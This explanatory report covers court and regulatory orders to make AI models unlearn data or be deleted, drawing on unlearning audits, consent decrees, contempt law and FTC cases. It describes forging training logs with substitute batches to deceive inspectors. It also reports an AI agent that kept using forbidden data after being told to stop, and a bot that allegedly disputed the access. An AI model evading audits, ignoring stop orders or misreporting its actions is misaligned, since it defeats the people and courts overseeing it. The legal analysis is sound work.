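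Even a reliable figure for the gap doesn't show whether the model uses race. If Black applicants earn less on average, a model that considers income but ignores race will approve a smaller share of them. Approval rates can also be equal when the model does use race, for example if the lender keeps the 30-point deduction and adds points afterwards to offset it.

Analysts usually account for differences in income by comparing otherwise similar applicants, but the result depends on what counts as similar. In the first Northside example, the model that could no longer see group membership predicted a 14% risk for everyone in Northside and 11% for everyone elsewhere. The gap between group A and everyone else is therefore zero within each neighbourhood but 1.8 points overall, entirely because the model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for group membership. An order that relies on such comparisons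 should list the factors the company may adjust for.

### Looking for the factor inside the model

A probe is a small model trained to predict a factor, such as race, from a larger model's internal signals. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those signals, but the larger model may not use it.

Suppose the last stage of a lender's network produces two numbers, one reflecting debts and the other race, and the score is 600 − 3 × the debt number + 0 × the race number. A probe would identify race perfectly, even though the race number has no effect on the score. Kim and colleagues found something close to this with race in their X-ray models.

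To test whether the model uses the information, an expert has to change the signals that carry it and see whether the decisions change. Even then, the change may miss part of the information or disturb something else. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the information is gone, because a more flexible probe might find it, as small neural networks did after LEACE had stopped linear probes from finding it. Probing is therefore better for deciding where to investigate than for proving that a company disobeyed.

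### Comparing with a retrained model

If the order is to remove the influence of certain records, the obvious comparison is with a model that never had them. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turn this comparison into a game:

1. A challenger trains a model on all the data.
2. An adversary chooses the records to forget.
3. The challenger makes one new model by unlearning those records and another, the "mirror" model, by retraining without them.
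4. The adversary receives both new models in random order and guesses which is which.

The adversary may also study the original model, the data and the unlearning method. The method passes only if no adversary with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

They played the game with image classifiers and a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They tested four unlearning methods, three without formal guarantees and one with a certificate, and ran 128 trials for each number of forgotten photographs. The adversary guessed correctly more than 60% of the time however many photographs were forgotten, and did better as the number grew. It was always right when the forgotten photographs made up a whole category. It was also always right in a separate test of the certified method with 1,000 forgotten photographs, regardless of how much noise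 was added.

The unlearned models could be detected because their outputs stayed much closer to the original model's than a retrained model's did, and because the methods without guarantees usually overdid the forgetting. Developers often judge unlearning by membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. They try to push the score on this test as low as possible, and the unlearned models often scored lower than models that had never been trained on the photographs.

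Brimhall and colleagues also prove that no unlearning method that always gives the same result can pass if training involves randomness. The adversary can run the method on the original model and check which of the two new models matches the result. Nearest-neighbour models pass because deleting the stored records gives the same model as retraining without them.

The game is too strict for a court. Suppose a company unlearns by retraining from scratch without the forbidden records, always using the same starting weights and keeping the remaining records in the same order. The adversary can repeat the process and recognise the result, so the company loses even though its model was never trained on the forbidden records. The game also requires someone to produce a retrained model, which the company could then use instead.

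Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, ask whether anyone can tell from the finished model which records it unlearned, which is closer to the judge's question. In a simple version, an auditor picks one of two batches of records at random. The company's method trains a model on that batch and the permitted data, then unlearns the batch. The auditor then checks whether a test can identify the batch from the finished model.

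If the method meets the definition of unlearning with δ = 0, the test can be right at most e^(2ε) ÷ (e^(2ε) + 1) of the time. If a company claims an ε of 0.1, that limit is 55%. If the test is right 90% of the time over many runs, ε must be at least about 1.1, so the company's claim is false.

The full audit, which uses more batches, often gave lower bounds on ε above 50 for methods without formal guarantees, including gradient ascent and further training on the permitted data. At that level, the definition would let a result be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so it provides no meaningful guarantee. For two methods with mathematical guarantees, the lower bounds were very small, consistent with those guarantees.

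The certified method's failure in the mirror game does not necessarily contradict this, because the teams tested different certified methods and asked different questions. An unlearned model can look different from a retrained one without revealing which records it forgot.

The audit can disprove a claim but not prove it, because a claim that passes might fail a better test. It also requires many runs of training and unlearning, and the auditor must know the starting weights and the order of the data. It therefore evaluates a company's method but cannot show that the company applied that method to the model in dispute.

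### Why the parameters alone cannot prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an expert cannot certify to a judge from a model's parameters that it was trained without the forbidden records, because training with or without those records can produce the same parameters.

The argument relies on how neural networks learn. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average. Suppose a batch contains one copied loan, which would raise a weight by 3, and one of the lender's own loans, which would raise it by 5. The program raises the weight by 4. A batch of two other loans from the lender, which would raise it by 2 and 6, would give the same result. Nobody can therefore tell from the weights after this step whether the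 copied loan was in the batch.

Larger batches make such coincidences easier to find, because their averages vary less. If σ² is the variance of the changes from single records and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's average lies at least t away from the overall average is at most σ² ÷ (b × t²). Making batches ten times larger cuts this limit to a tenth.

A training log does not prove that a company has retrained its model without the forbidden records, because the company can forge the log. The log records the weights at each step and the batch used, and an inspector repeats the steps to check that the numbers match. To forge it, the company can take the log of its original run, replace every batch that contains a forbidden record with a permitted batch that has nearly the same effect, and present the result as a log of retraining. The forged log passes inspection even though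 the model has not changed.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To hide the use of one image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose effect was closest to the original batch's. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights typically differed from the recorded ones by about a millionth. When the team drew substitutes from only a sixtieth of the images, the difference stayed below one ten-thousandth. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

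Forgery would be harder for the lender with 2,000 copied records among 10,000. Almost every batch of 100 would contain at least one copied record, so the lender would have to replace nearly every batch. If it tried ten substitutes each time, the forgery would take about ten times as much computing as honest retraining. The lender might still do this to keep a more accurate model. Thudi and colleagues say that their forgery might not defeat every way of checking a log.

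"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a company can support a claim of unlearning only by showing, under outside scrutiny, that it carried out a suitable procedure. A mathematical certificate has the same limitation, since someone must confirm that the company ran the certified method. The paper suggests verifiable computing, which can prove which data went into a calculation. However, a company could still run the calculation on substitute batches picked for the purpose, so inspectors would also need to control where the data came from.

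More simply, a court could have an outside expert hold the permitted records, choose the starting weights and the order of the records, and then watch the retraining or repeat parts of it. Because the expert fixes the order in advance, the company cannot pick convenient batches afterwards.

### What the RealPage monitor may inspect

The RealPage decree puts RealPage under an outside monitor, whom the Department of Justice selects, the court appoints and RealPage pays. The monitor may interview employees, read company records and inspect the software's code. RealPage must also hand over documents showing how it trains its models, how the software sets rents, and whether it uses or shares nonpublic data. The monitor can hire consultants at RealPage's expense. RealPage may object to the monitor's actions only by alleging malfeasance.

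The monitor reports to the department every year and serves for three years after the first work plan becomes final. The department can extend this by up to 18 months. Unless the decree ends early, at least two and a half of its seven years will pass without a monitor. Throughout the decree, the department can still inspect the code and demand written answers under oath. RealPage's general counsel must also certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the rules on data and software features.

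The decree also allows inspection of "pseudocode", which it defines as any plain-language description of the steps in an algorithm, but it does not require RealPage to write any. If RealPage has none, or only an outdated description, the monitor has to work from the code and other documents, although the department could ask for a written explanation. According to its *Competitive Impact Statement*, the department can also obtain documents on changes to how RealPage trains the software.

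Pseudocode would be most useful for checking the guardrails, because engineers wrote those as explicit rules. Accurate pseudocode for a trained model might contain only an instruction to multiply certain inputs by fitted parameters, which reveals nothing about what the model learned from competitors' leases.

The decree does not mention access to the parameters or a right to run the models on test cases, such as the invented users Guidehouse used at Meta. The monitor could probably insist on both, because RealPage must give full access to its records and facilities, and the monitor may take any steps that it and the department consider necessary. Records of the training runs matter more than either for checking the main training rule, which concerns the age and source of the data.

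Tenants may never learn what the monitor finds, because the department and the monitor cannot share the reports outside the federal executive branch, except in legal proceedings involving the United States or where the law requires it.

The proposed decree for Willow Bridge includes a weaker check. If the company uses pricing software from a vendor other than RealPage, it must send the Department of Justice the vendor's certification that the product complies. This gives the department someone to hold responsible but no independent evidence that the software complies.

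### How much inspection is enough?

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models inspection as a game between a company and an auditor. When people ask the company to delete their data, the company chooses ε, which sets how thoroughly it unlearns the data. A smaller ε removes more of the data's influence but makes the model less accurate. The auditor decides how many independent tests to run. If the model fails any of them, the auditor imposes a fine and orders the company to unlearn the data properly.

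Repeated tests catch more violations, but they can also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five tests will detect it. If each also has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a model that complies, at least one of the five will fail such a model 23% of the time. A judge who treated any single failure as a violation would need tests with very few false alarms.

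In the game, the auditor can sometimes inspect less when people ask for more deletions. Under the game's assumptions, the loss of accuracy is proportional to the square of the share of data deleted, divided by ε, so doubling the share quadruples the loss unless the company chooses a larger ε. The company responds by choosing a larger ε, which means it unlearns less thoroughly and the violation is easier to detect.

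Lin and colleagues also find that announcing the level of inspection in advance is more cost-effective than keeping it secret, because the company can adjust its behaviour to the risk of a fine. In their experiments, announced inspections raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an existing approach, and the company's by up to 75%. The first figure may be so large mainly because the auditor gained very little under the existing approach. Lin and colleagues also assume that the company knows how thoroughly it has unlearned the data, but a company trying to remove a racial association may not know this.

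RealPage's monitor has to show the company a proposed work plan every year, and RealPage has 14 days to comment. This resembles an announced inspection. If the plan lists the exact test cases, the company can correct its model for those cases alone, so the plan could give only the number and type of tests.

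## What happens when a company says it cannot comply?

Judges are used to people obeying orders. Lemley and Casey expect them to have little patience with the uncertainties of machine learning, and even less with lawyers who say that a client cannot comply. In the United States, a company has two main chances to argue that it cannot comply. Before a judge issues an order, the company can object that the terms are too vague to follow. If the other side later accuses it of contempt, it can try to prove that it was unable to obey.

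### What an injunction has to spell out

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction and restraining order from a federal court to give reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, without referring to the complaint or another document. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the Supreme Court said the rule prevents confusion and protects people from being held in contempt of orders too vague to understand.

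An order telling the lender in the loan example to "stop relying on race" would be open to challenge because it could mean several things. An order to remove race from the inputs, or to retrain without 2,000 listed records, would easily be specific enough. An order to remove the learned association would probably have to name a test, the applicants to run it on, and the largest acceptable gap.

Lemley and Casey see a further problem with putting injunctions into code. People read unwritten exceptions into an order. If a judge forbids a landowner to cut lumber, nobody expects a contempt finding for cutting down a rotten tree that is about to fall on a neighbour's house. Software has no such exception unless an engineer writes it. They conclude that an effective order needs extreme foresight and precision, and doubt that courts will manage this. Rule 65(d) requires less. The company has to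 be able to tell what the order forbids, but the judge does not have to foresee every way the company might obey it badly.

### An order covering an unknown number of songs

In October 2023, music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic for using their lyrics to train Claude. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. The injunction would have required Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to stop using the publishers' lyrics to train future models.

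The two sides settled the first request on 30 December 2024, and Judge Eumi Lee entered their agreement as an order three days later. Quinn Emanuel's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Anthropic must maintain its guardrails and apply them consistently to new models and products. If Claude still produces the publishers' lyrics, the publishers can use the order's dispute procedure. This procedure matters because the publishers had said that the guardrails "appear far from perfect", and it lets both sides deal with individual failures without treating each one as contempt.

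Lee denied the second request on 25 March 2025, even though it was much milder than an order to unlearn. The publishers wanted Anthropic to leave out lyrics they owned or controlled when it trained new models. They had made clear that they were not asking it to retrain existing models or withdraw them from sale.

It was hard to work out which lyrics the request covered. The request went beyond the 500 works listed in the case to potentially hundreds of thousands of songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. The judge found its scope "elusive and poorly defined", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports. The publishers had not said how many songs it covered or offered a "concrete or definitive way" for Anthropic to find out or to comply. Sookman (2025),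 in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, quotes the judge's further concern that the order might cover works the publishers had not shown they owned.

Anthropic argued that excluding an "undefined amount of unknown material" would be "virtually impossible", according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025). TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that it also pointed out that lyrics appear all over the internet. So Anthropic would have had to identify the songs and then find every copy.

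A better-drafted order could have dealt with much of this. Suppose it had listed the full text of 500 songs and required Anthropic to remove any passage that shared 20 consecutive words with one of them. The search would miss translations and badly misheard lyrics, and would catch some reviews that quote a verse. But Anthropic would know what it had to do, and an inspector could repeat the search.

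Li concludes in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* that the obstacle was a lack of legal clarity rather than technical infeasibility. That is a fair reading, since the judge did not find that Anthropic could not filter its data. But the two problems are hard to separate in practice, because engineers cannot filter out material that nobody has defined.

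The publishers also failed to show irreparable harm, so a clear list of songs would not have won them the injunction. The judge found that the alleged damage to their reputations came mostly from Claude's outputs, which the guardrails agreement already covered. They had not identified any licensing deal they had lost or had to renegotiate on worse terms, or shown that money could not make up for such losses. Sookman adds that the judge would not define a market for training licences while it was unsettled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use and so needs no licence.

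At a later hearing, the parties were still arguing about fair use, and the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. If the publishers win, they could ask for a permanent injunction on a fuller record, but they would still need to say which songs it covers.

### Proving that compliance is impossible

Courts usually enforce an order through civil contempt, which aims to secure obedience or compensate the other side. In *Dias v. Dias* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the test that federal courts in the western states use. A party is in civil contempt if it disobeys a "specific and definite court order" by failing to take "all reasonable steps within the party's power to comply".

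The party alleging contempt must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than showing that it probably happened. A few technical violations are not enough, and "substantial compliance" is a defence, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in a case brought by Lauri Valjakka. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled out civil contempt where there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order barred the conduct.

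In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court held that a party can be in civil contempt without meaning to disobey a court order. A lender could therefore be in contempt if nightly updates cause its model to start penalising applicants by race again, even though nobody chose to bring the penalty back. The lender would have a much better answer to a contempt claim if it had tested the model regularly and corrected it as soon as the penalty reappeared.

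A party that cannot comply has a defence, but it must produce evidence of its inability. The leading case is *United States v. Rylander* (1983), in which a company president failed to hand over business records to the tax authorities. He swore that he did not have them, then refused to answer questions about that claim. The Supreme Court held that he had the burden of producing evidence that he was presently unable to comply, and that relying on his right to silence did not meet that burden.

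The Court also held that a party cannot use a contempt hearing to reargue the basis of the original order. A company that cannot comply should therefore say so early. If the lender says nothing when the judge orders it to retrain, it may later be unable to argue that retraining was already impossible then, though it could still show that retraining had since become impossible.

Federal courts in the western states require a party to show "categorically and in detail" why it cannot comply. For an order about a trained model, that probably means evidence of which methods the company tried, how it tested the results, and why it could not use a different system. A statement that researchers have not solved unlearning would be much too general, even for the orders where it is true.

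Judges are sceptical when a party has caused its own inability to comply. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple had put money in a Cook Islands trust, and the trustee refused to return it when a court ordered its return. The Ninth Circuit upheld a contempt finding because the couple had not proved that the money was out of their control. The Eleventh Circuit went further in *In re Lawrence* (2002), another offshore trust case, and held that impossibility is no defence for someone who is responsible for it.

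Coercion is pointless if the person can no longer do what the court wants. In *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), the Supreme Court said that a court should not jail someone to force an act beyond their power, such as handing over property they no longer have, even if they disposed of it improperly. A court can still respond to the earlier misconduct in other ways, such as through a prosecution.

These cases suggest that timing and motive would matter for the lender. It would have a weak excuse if it deleted its own 8,000 loan records after the judge ordered it to retrain, and a stronger one if it had deleted them years earlier under an ordinary privacy policy. But even a good excuse for not repairing the model does not justify continuing to use it, and a judge who cannot get a repair may order the company to delete the model.

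High cost is different from inability to comply, but a company that finds an order too expensive can ask the court to modify it under Rule 60(b). For a consent decree, the Supreme Court's decision in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) requires a significant change in circumstances, such as one that makes compliance substantially more onerous. A company usually cannot rely on a problem it expected when it signed the decree.

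### The agent that kept running

In 2026 a court had to decide whether telling an AI agent to stop is enough. Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown in the Northern District of California, alleging that he had secretly started a competing company, Signyl, while still working for Capconvert, and had used Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's machine-learning models. The court issued a temporary restraining order, which is a short-term emergency injunction, and then a preliminary injunction on 26 May, according to Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026).

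The restraining order barred Brown and Signyl from using Capconvert's information, or any bots or agents developed, trained or prompted using that information or with reference to it. Brown had to stop using those agents, but he did not have to remove anything from them. Under this wording, a court does not need to determine what an agent has learned, only how it was developed, trained or prompted, which it can establish from files and logs.

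According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), Brown admitted that agents had continued to use Capconvert's information after the order. He said he had told the agent "Stop working" and to disable all its scheduled jobs, and he attributed the later activity to a "background process remaining alive". The order had told him not to use such agents at all, and on 28 July a magistrate judge rejected his distinction between the agent's actions and his own, saying that it "rings hollow".

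Typing an instruction is an unreliable way to stop an agent, because the language model may not follow it and a job that is already running may never receive it. The owner can instead end the running processes, delete any scheduled jobs and cancel the agent's access to files. Those steps do not depend on how the model responds, so Brown would have found it hard to prove that he was unable to stop his agents.

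Brown may already have had a reason to doubt written instructions. Tushnet describes a document, apparently a prompt, that reminded an agent of "the most important rule you have" and stated that it had broken the rule on 26 February. Brown said he had wanted to make clear to any agent that it should not open Capconvert's files. Another bot allegedly "disputed" that the access had happened. Tushnet expects that finding out whether it did will take many expensive hours of lawyers' time.

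Brown also argued that he was "merely a lay person". The judge replied that Brown had apparently not asked a technical expert whether his method would work, and that it was "self-evidently problematic" to make a technical argument while admitting he lacked the expertise. This fits the requirement to take all reasonable steps, under which a company that does not understand its model may have to hire someone who does.

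The contempt proceedings continued after the July ruling. The judge also ordered Brown and Signyl to explain why the court should not hold them in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices.

Faegre Drinker suggests that other plaintiffs ask for similar wording in their restraining orders. The wording is easy to enforce but very broad. Read literally, it could cover a new agent whose only connection to Capconvert is an instruction to stay away from its files. It also caused unusually little disruption to Signyl, which had no clients. When the court weighed the hardship to each side, it asked "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" An injunction would shut down far more at a hospital or bank that had used one disputed file in a system it relied on every day.

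### When someone else built the model

Many companies use models that they did not build and cannot change. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d), an injunction binds the parties to the case, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. A vendor is not normally bound just because it sold the software, so unless the vendor is a party, a judge usually cannot order it to retrain the model.

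The proposed decree for Willow Bridge, filed in July 2026, deals with this by putting conditions on the customer's purchases. According to the Department of Justice, if Willow Bridge wants to use pricing software from an outside vendor, it must:

1. Notify the department 30 days before it starts using the product.
2. Obtain the vendor's certification that the product meets the data limits in either the Willow Bridge decree or the RealPage decree. RealPage's own products are exempt.
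3. Accept a court-appointed monitor, at its own expense, if it uses a product without the required certification.

The certification covers training as well as use. Under the Willow Bridge decree, a product may not contain a pricing model trained on other owners' nonpublic data. Willow Bridge could not tell by using the software whether its model was trained on such data, but the vendor should know.

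The department has less power to check the answer, because the decree lets it inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own software but gives it no similar right over a vendor's. A false certificate would not make the product lawful, because the decree separately forbids Willow Bridge from using software that breaks the data limits. But the certificate would help Willow Bridge argue that it had taken all reasonable steps.

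This arrangement depends on bargaining power. A vendor has a strong reason to sign a certificate for a customer as large as Willow Bridge. A small lender that licenses a credit model from a large supplier might ask for the same certificate and get no reply. It would then have to find another product or go without one.

### Promising not to plead hardship

In its decree, Willow Bridge states that it can and will provide the required relief, and that it "will not later raise a claim of hardship or difficulty" as grounds for modifying any provision. RealPage made a similar promise. These promises largely rule out a Rule 60(b) request based on cost or inconvenience, which is a common response to a difficult order.

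The wording does not mention the defence of inability, so Willow Bridge could presumably still try to prove in a contempt case that it could not comply. But it would have to explain why it had told the court that it could. The promise carried little risk for RealPage, which retrained its models regularly anyway. A company that agreed to remove a racial association from a neural network would take a much larger risk, because it might not know whether any method would work.

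Other terms make it easier to hold Willow Bridge in contempt. The department only has to prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. If expert tests showed a 70% chance that Willow Bridge trained its software on forbidden data, that would be enough under the decree, but probably not under the usual standard of clear and convincing evidence. Because much of the evidence about what a model learned is statistical, the lower standard could change the outcome of a case.

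Willow Bridge also agreed that the court can enforce any provision that is specific and reasonably detailed as the court interprets it, "whether or not it is clear and unambiguous on its face". This weakens the protection a company normally gets from an unclear order. If the department succeeds in enforcing the decree, Willow Bridge must pay its legal and expert costs, and the department can ask the court to extend the decree.

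### Clearview and the faces from British Columbia

A Canadian case shows how a regulator can write an order for a company that says it cannot identify the forbidden data. Clearview AI sells a facial-recognition service based on billions of photographs collected from the internet. It converts each face into a set of numbers its software can compare with others. In December 2021 the privacy commissioner of British Columbia ordered Clearview not to offer the service in the province using images collected there without consent. The company also had to make "best efforts" to stop collecting such images and to delete the images and facial data it already had.

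Clearview objected that it could not tell from a photograph whether the person was in British Columbia. But when it faced lawsuits under an Illinois privacy law, it had said that it was blocking photographs with location data from that state and avoiding websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the commissioner's order in December 2024, rejecting Clearview's argument that it was unenforceable.

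Clearview and Anthropic each said that it could not recognise the material it had to exclude. One difference is that the commissioner asked for best efforts, not complete success. Filters like those in Illinois would miss a portrait from Vancouver that had no location data, and would also remove photographs of tourists. Under a best-efforts order, such mistakes are not automatically violations, but the company and the regulator can disagree about how much effort is enough, especially if a better filter would cost more.

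### Has a court ordered unlearning after a contested case?

No court in these disputes ordered a company, after a trial and over its objections, to make a trained model unlearn a factor. RealPage, Willow Bridge, Meta and Earnest all negotiated their terms. Brown's case comes closer because the court imposed restrictions on him, but it did so before trial and banned the use of his agents without requiring him to change them. Clearview fought its order and lost, but the order came from a regulator and concerned stored images and facial data, which a company can delete one by one. After the Concord decision, Li thought unlearning was still far from being a viable remedy.

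Without such a case, it is unclear how the contempt rules would apply to a repair that partly works. If a judge ordered a lender to remove a 30-point racial penalty, and the lender's best efforts reduced it to two points, the lender could argue that it had taken every reasonable step and that the result was substantial compliance. A Black applicant who missed the cut-off by one point could answer that the order required the lender to remove the penalty, and that the lender could have gone back to a scorecard without one.

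## When is the whole model ordered deleted?

An order to delete a whole model leaves much less to dispute than an order to remove a behaviour it learned. A lender that has cut a racial penalty from 30 points to two can argue that two is close enough. If the lender must delete the model, the only question is whether it still has it, and no one has to work out what the model learned or how large a gap to tolerate. An inspector can see whether the lender's systems still run the model, but it is harder to be sure that no copy survives on a backup.

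Regulators often call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement" and have mostly used it against companies that misused data. In *Explaining model disgorgement*, LaLonde compares removing data from a trained model to recovering the butter from a baked cake. An order to remove only the data's effects can therefore in practice require destroying the model.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the orders that followed. These are some of the main ones:

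| Year | Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete, besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | It deceived Facebook users to get their data, then used the data to target ads | "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data |
| 2021 | Everalbum | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data |
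| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | It unlawfully collected children's data through a weight-loss app | Nearly the same wording as for Everalbum |
| 2023 | Ring | It mishandled video recordings from customers' cameras | Models developed from reviewing the recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" |
| 2024 | Rite Aid | Its face-recognition system wrongly identified customers as criminals | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" |

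Everalbum had ninety days to comply, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

Under the words "in whole or in part", the lender in the loan example would lose its whole model even if it had trained it on only one copied record. The Ring order is unusual in excusing the company from deletion that is technically infeasible. Deleting a file is rarely difficult, but the exception might matter for a model that Ring had built into other products.

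Rite Aid is the closest of these cases to an order about discrimination, because the FTC objected to how the system treated people as well as to where the data came from. The order also made Rite Aid tell third parties that had received the data to delete any models they had trained on it. In a 2025 review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski describes Christina Lee's argument that the FTC has been using two different remedies. One takes away a model because its training data was unlawful. The other resembles a product recall, which requires a pattern of hazardous defects but not proof that the maker did anything wrong.

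The recall theory suits a racial penalty much better, because the lender may have collected all its records lawfully. Recalls also range from a warning label or a repair to a halt in sales, so a regulator using this approach would not have to start with deletion.

The FTC did not seek deletion of models every time it could have. When it accused Amazon in 2023 of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, it let the company keep its existing models. Amazon only had to stop creating or improving models with recordings that the law required it to delete.

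### Is the FTC giving the remedy up?

The last deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists, against the location-data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, date from 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration. Later that year the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the FTC now wants evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

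On 30 March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. OkCupid broke its privacy policy in 2014 by giving about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The order bars the two dating companies from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The order did not require Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, to delete its models.

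Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference the same day that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained available, according to Law360.

On 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and on 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Publicity and a politician's questions therefore led Clarifai to delete models that the settlement had not required it to delete. But its statement to the congressional office about the models was voluntary, so it gives the public less assurance than compliance with an order would.

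### The case for taking the model as well as the data

Companies usually misuse data to build something. If they have to give back the data but can keep the model, they may keep most of the benefit. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this point in 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the algorithm the data had improved. Two years later, Chopra praised the Everalbum order for making the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

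Suppose a company spends $4 million training a model on photos it has no right to use, and expects the model to earn $10 million. The FTC has an even chance of catching it before the model earns anything. If the penalty is a $3 million fine and the loss of the photos, the company's expected profit is 10 − 4 − 1.5 = $4.5 million. If the penalty also includes deleting the model, expected earnings fall to $5 million, and the company can expect to lose 4 + 1.5 − 5 = $0.5 million.

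A fine of more than $12 million would deter the company just as well. But Wilf-Townsend sees no reason to think that existing fines and damages are close to the right level, and courts often refuse to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy. A fine for past conduct also lets the company keep using the model, which may reveal personal information or make sensitive guesses about people who were never in the training data.

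The FTC has another reason to want model deletion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the part of the FTC Act the agency had used to recover money from wrongdoers did not authorize such recovery. Kaminski suggests in the Jotwell review that the commissioners who promoted deletion may have been building a replacement. The OkCupid settlement shows why the agency might need one, since OkCupid paid nothing because the FTC cannot fine a company for that type of first offence.

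Deletion deters less when it comes late. Clarifai received the photos twelve years before it announced the deletion, and by then it had probably made most of the money it ever would from any early model trained on them.

### When one bad record condemns a model

Wilf-Townsend accepts most of this reasoning but argues that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a developer must delete the whole model if it was trained on any amount of unlawful data. The rule did little harm in the early cases, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had apparently built specialised tools largely from the data in dispute. It works badly for large language models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A 500-word blog post would be about one part in 20 billion of that, yet the rule would still require OpenAI to delete the model if it had used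 the post unlawfully.

Private lawsuits make this more worrying. A regulator can choose not to ask for deletion, but a blogger who has lost a few hundred dollars could threaten to seek the deletion of a model that cost tens of millions to train, and demand a settlement far larger than the loss.

Wilf-Townsend also argues that "disgorgement" is the wrong name for model deletion. True disgorgement takes away only the profit attributable to the unlawful conduct, whereas deletion takes the whole model, however little the unlawful data contributed. He classes deletion as an order about future conduct, because it stops the company from using the model and transfers no money. This helps the FTC, since the *AMG* decision left it free to seek orders of that kind. But it also means a court should weigh fairness and the public interest before ordering deletion, as it would for any injunction.

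He proposes that a judge begin with a rough estimate of the model's value and of how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the judge should look at three other things:

- **Culpability.** A company that knowingly broke the law deserves less protection than one that bought a dataset in good faith.
- **Hardship.** The judge compares what the company would lose with the harm the model would go on causing, and considers outsiders such as patients or businesses that depend on it. Courts do something similar when a building extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. They usually let it stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know.
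- **Alternatives.** Further training, output filters or a fee for each infringing output might do enough at lower cost.

Kaminski objects that estimating how much the data contributed could bring back the valuation problems that made deletion attractive. The objection is strongest for mid-sized models, or for a general model that a company has fine-tuned on unlawful data. A single novel's contribution to GPT-4 is obvious without a calculation. The lender could measure the contribution directly by training a second model without the 2,000 copied records and comparing the two. It would then have a lawful replacement, so losing the old model would do it little harm. Since it also took the records without permission, it would have a weak case for keeping the old model.

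The test is less useful for race. If the lender obtained all its data lawfully, none of the model's value comes from unlawful data, so the judge would have to rely on the harm the model causes and on the alternatives.

### Destroying a model under copyright law

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act expressly allows a court to "order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of articles that can be used to reproduce unlawful copies. The New York Times relied on this section when it sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its journalism.

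Wilf-Townsend thinks the section plausibly covers a model that can generate copies of its training texts. The section would not cover a loan-scoring model, which produces only scores. Even where the section applies, the word "may" leaves the decision to the judge, who uses the ordinary test for a permanent injunction: whether the injury is irreparable, whether money would be an inadequate remedy, the balance of hardships and the public interest. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion under any law.

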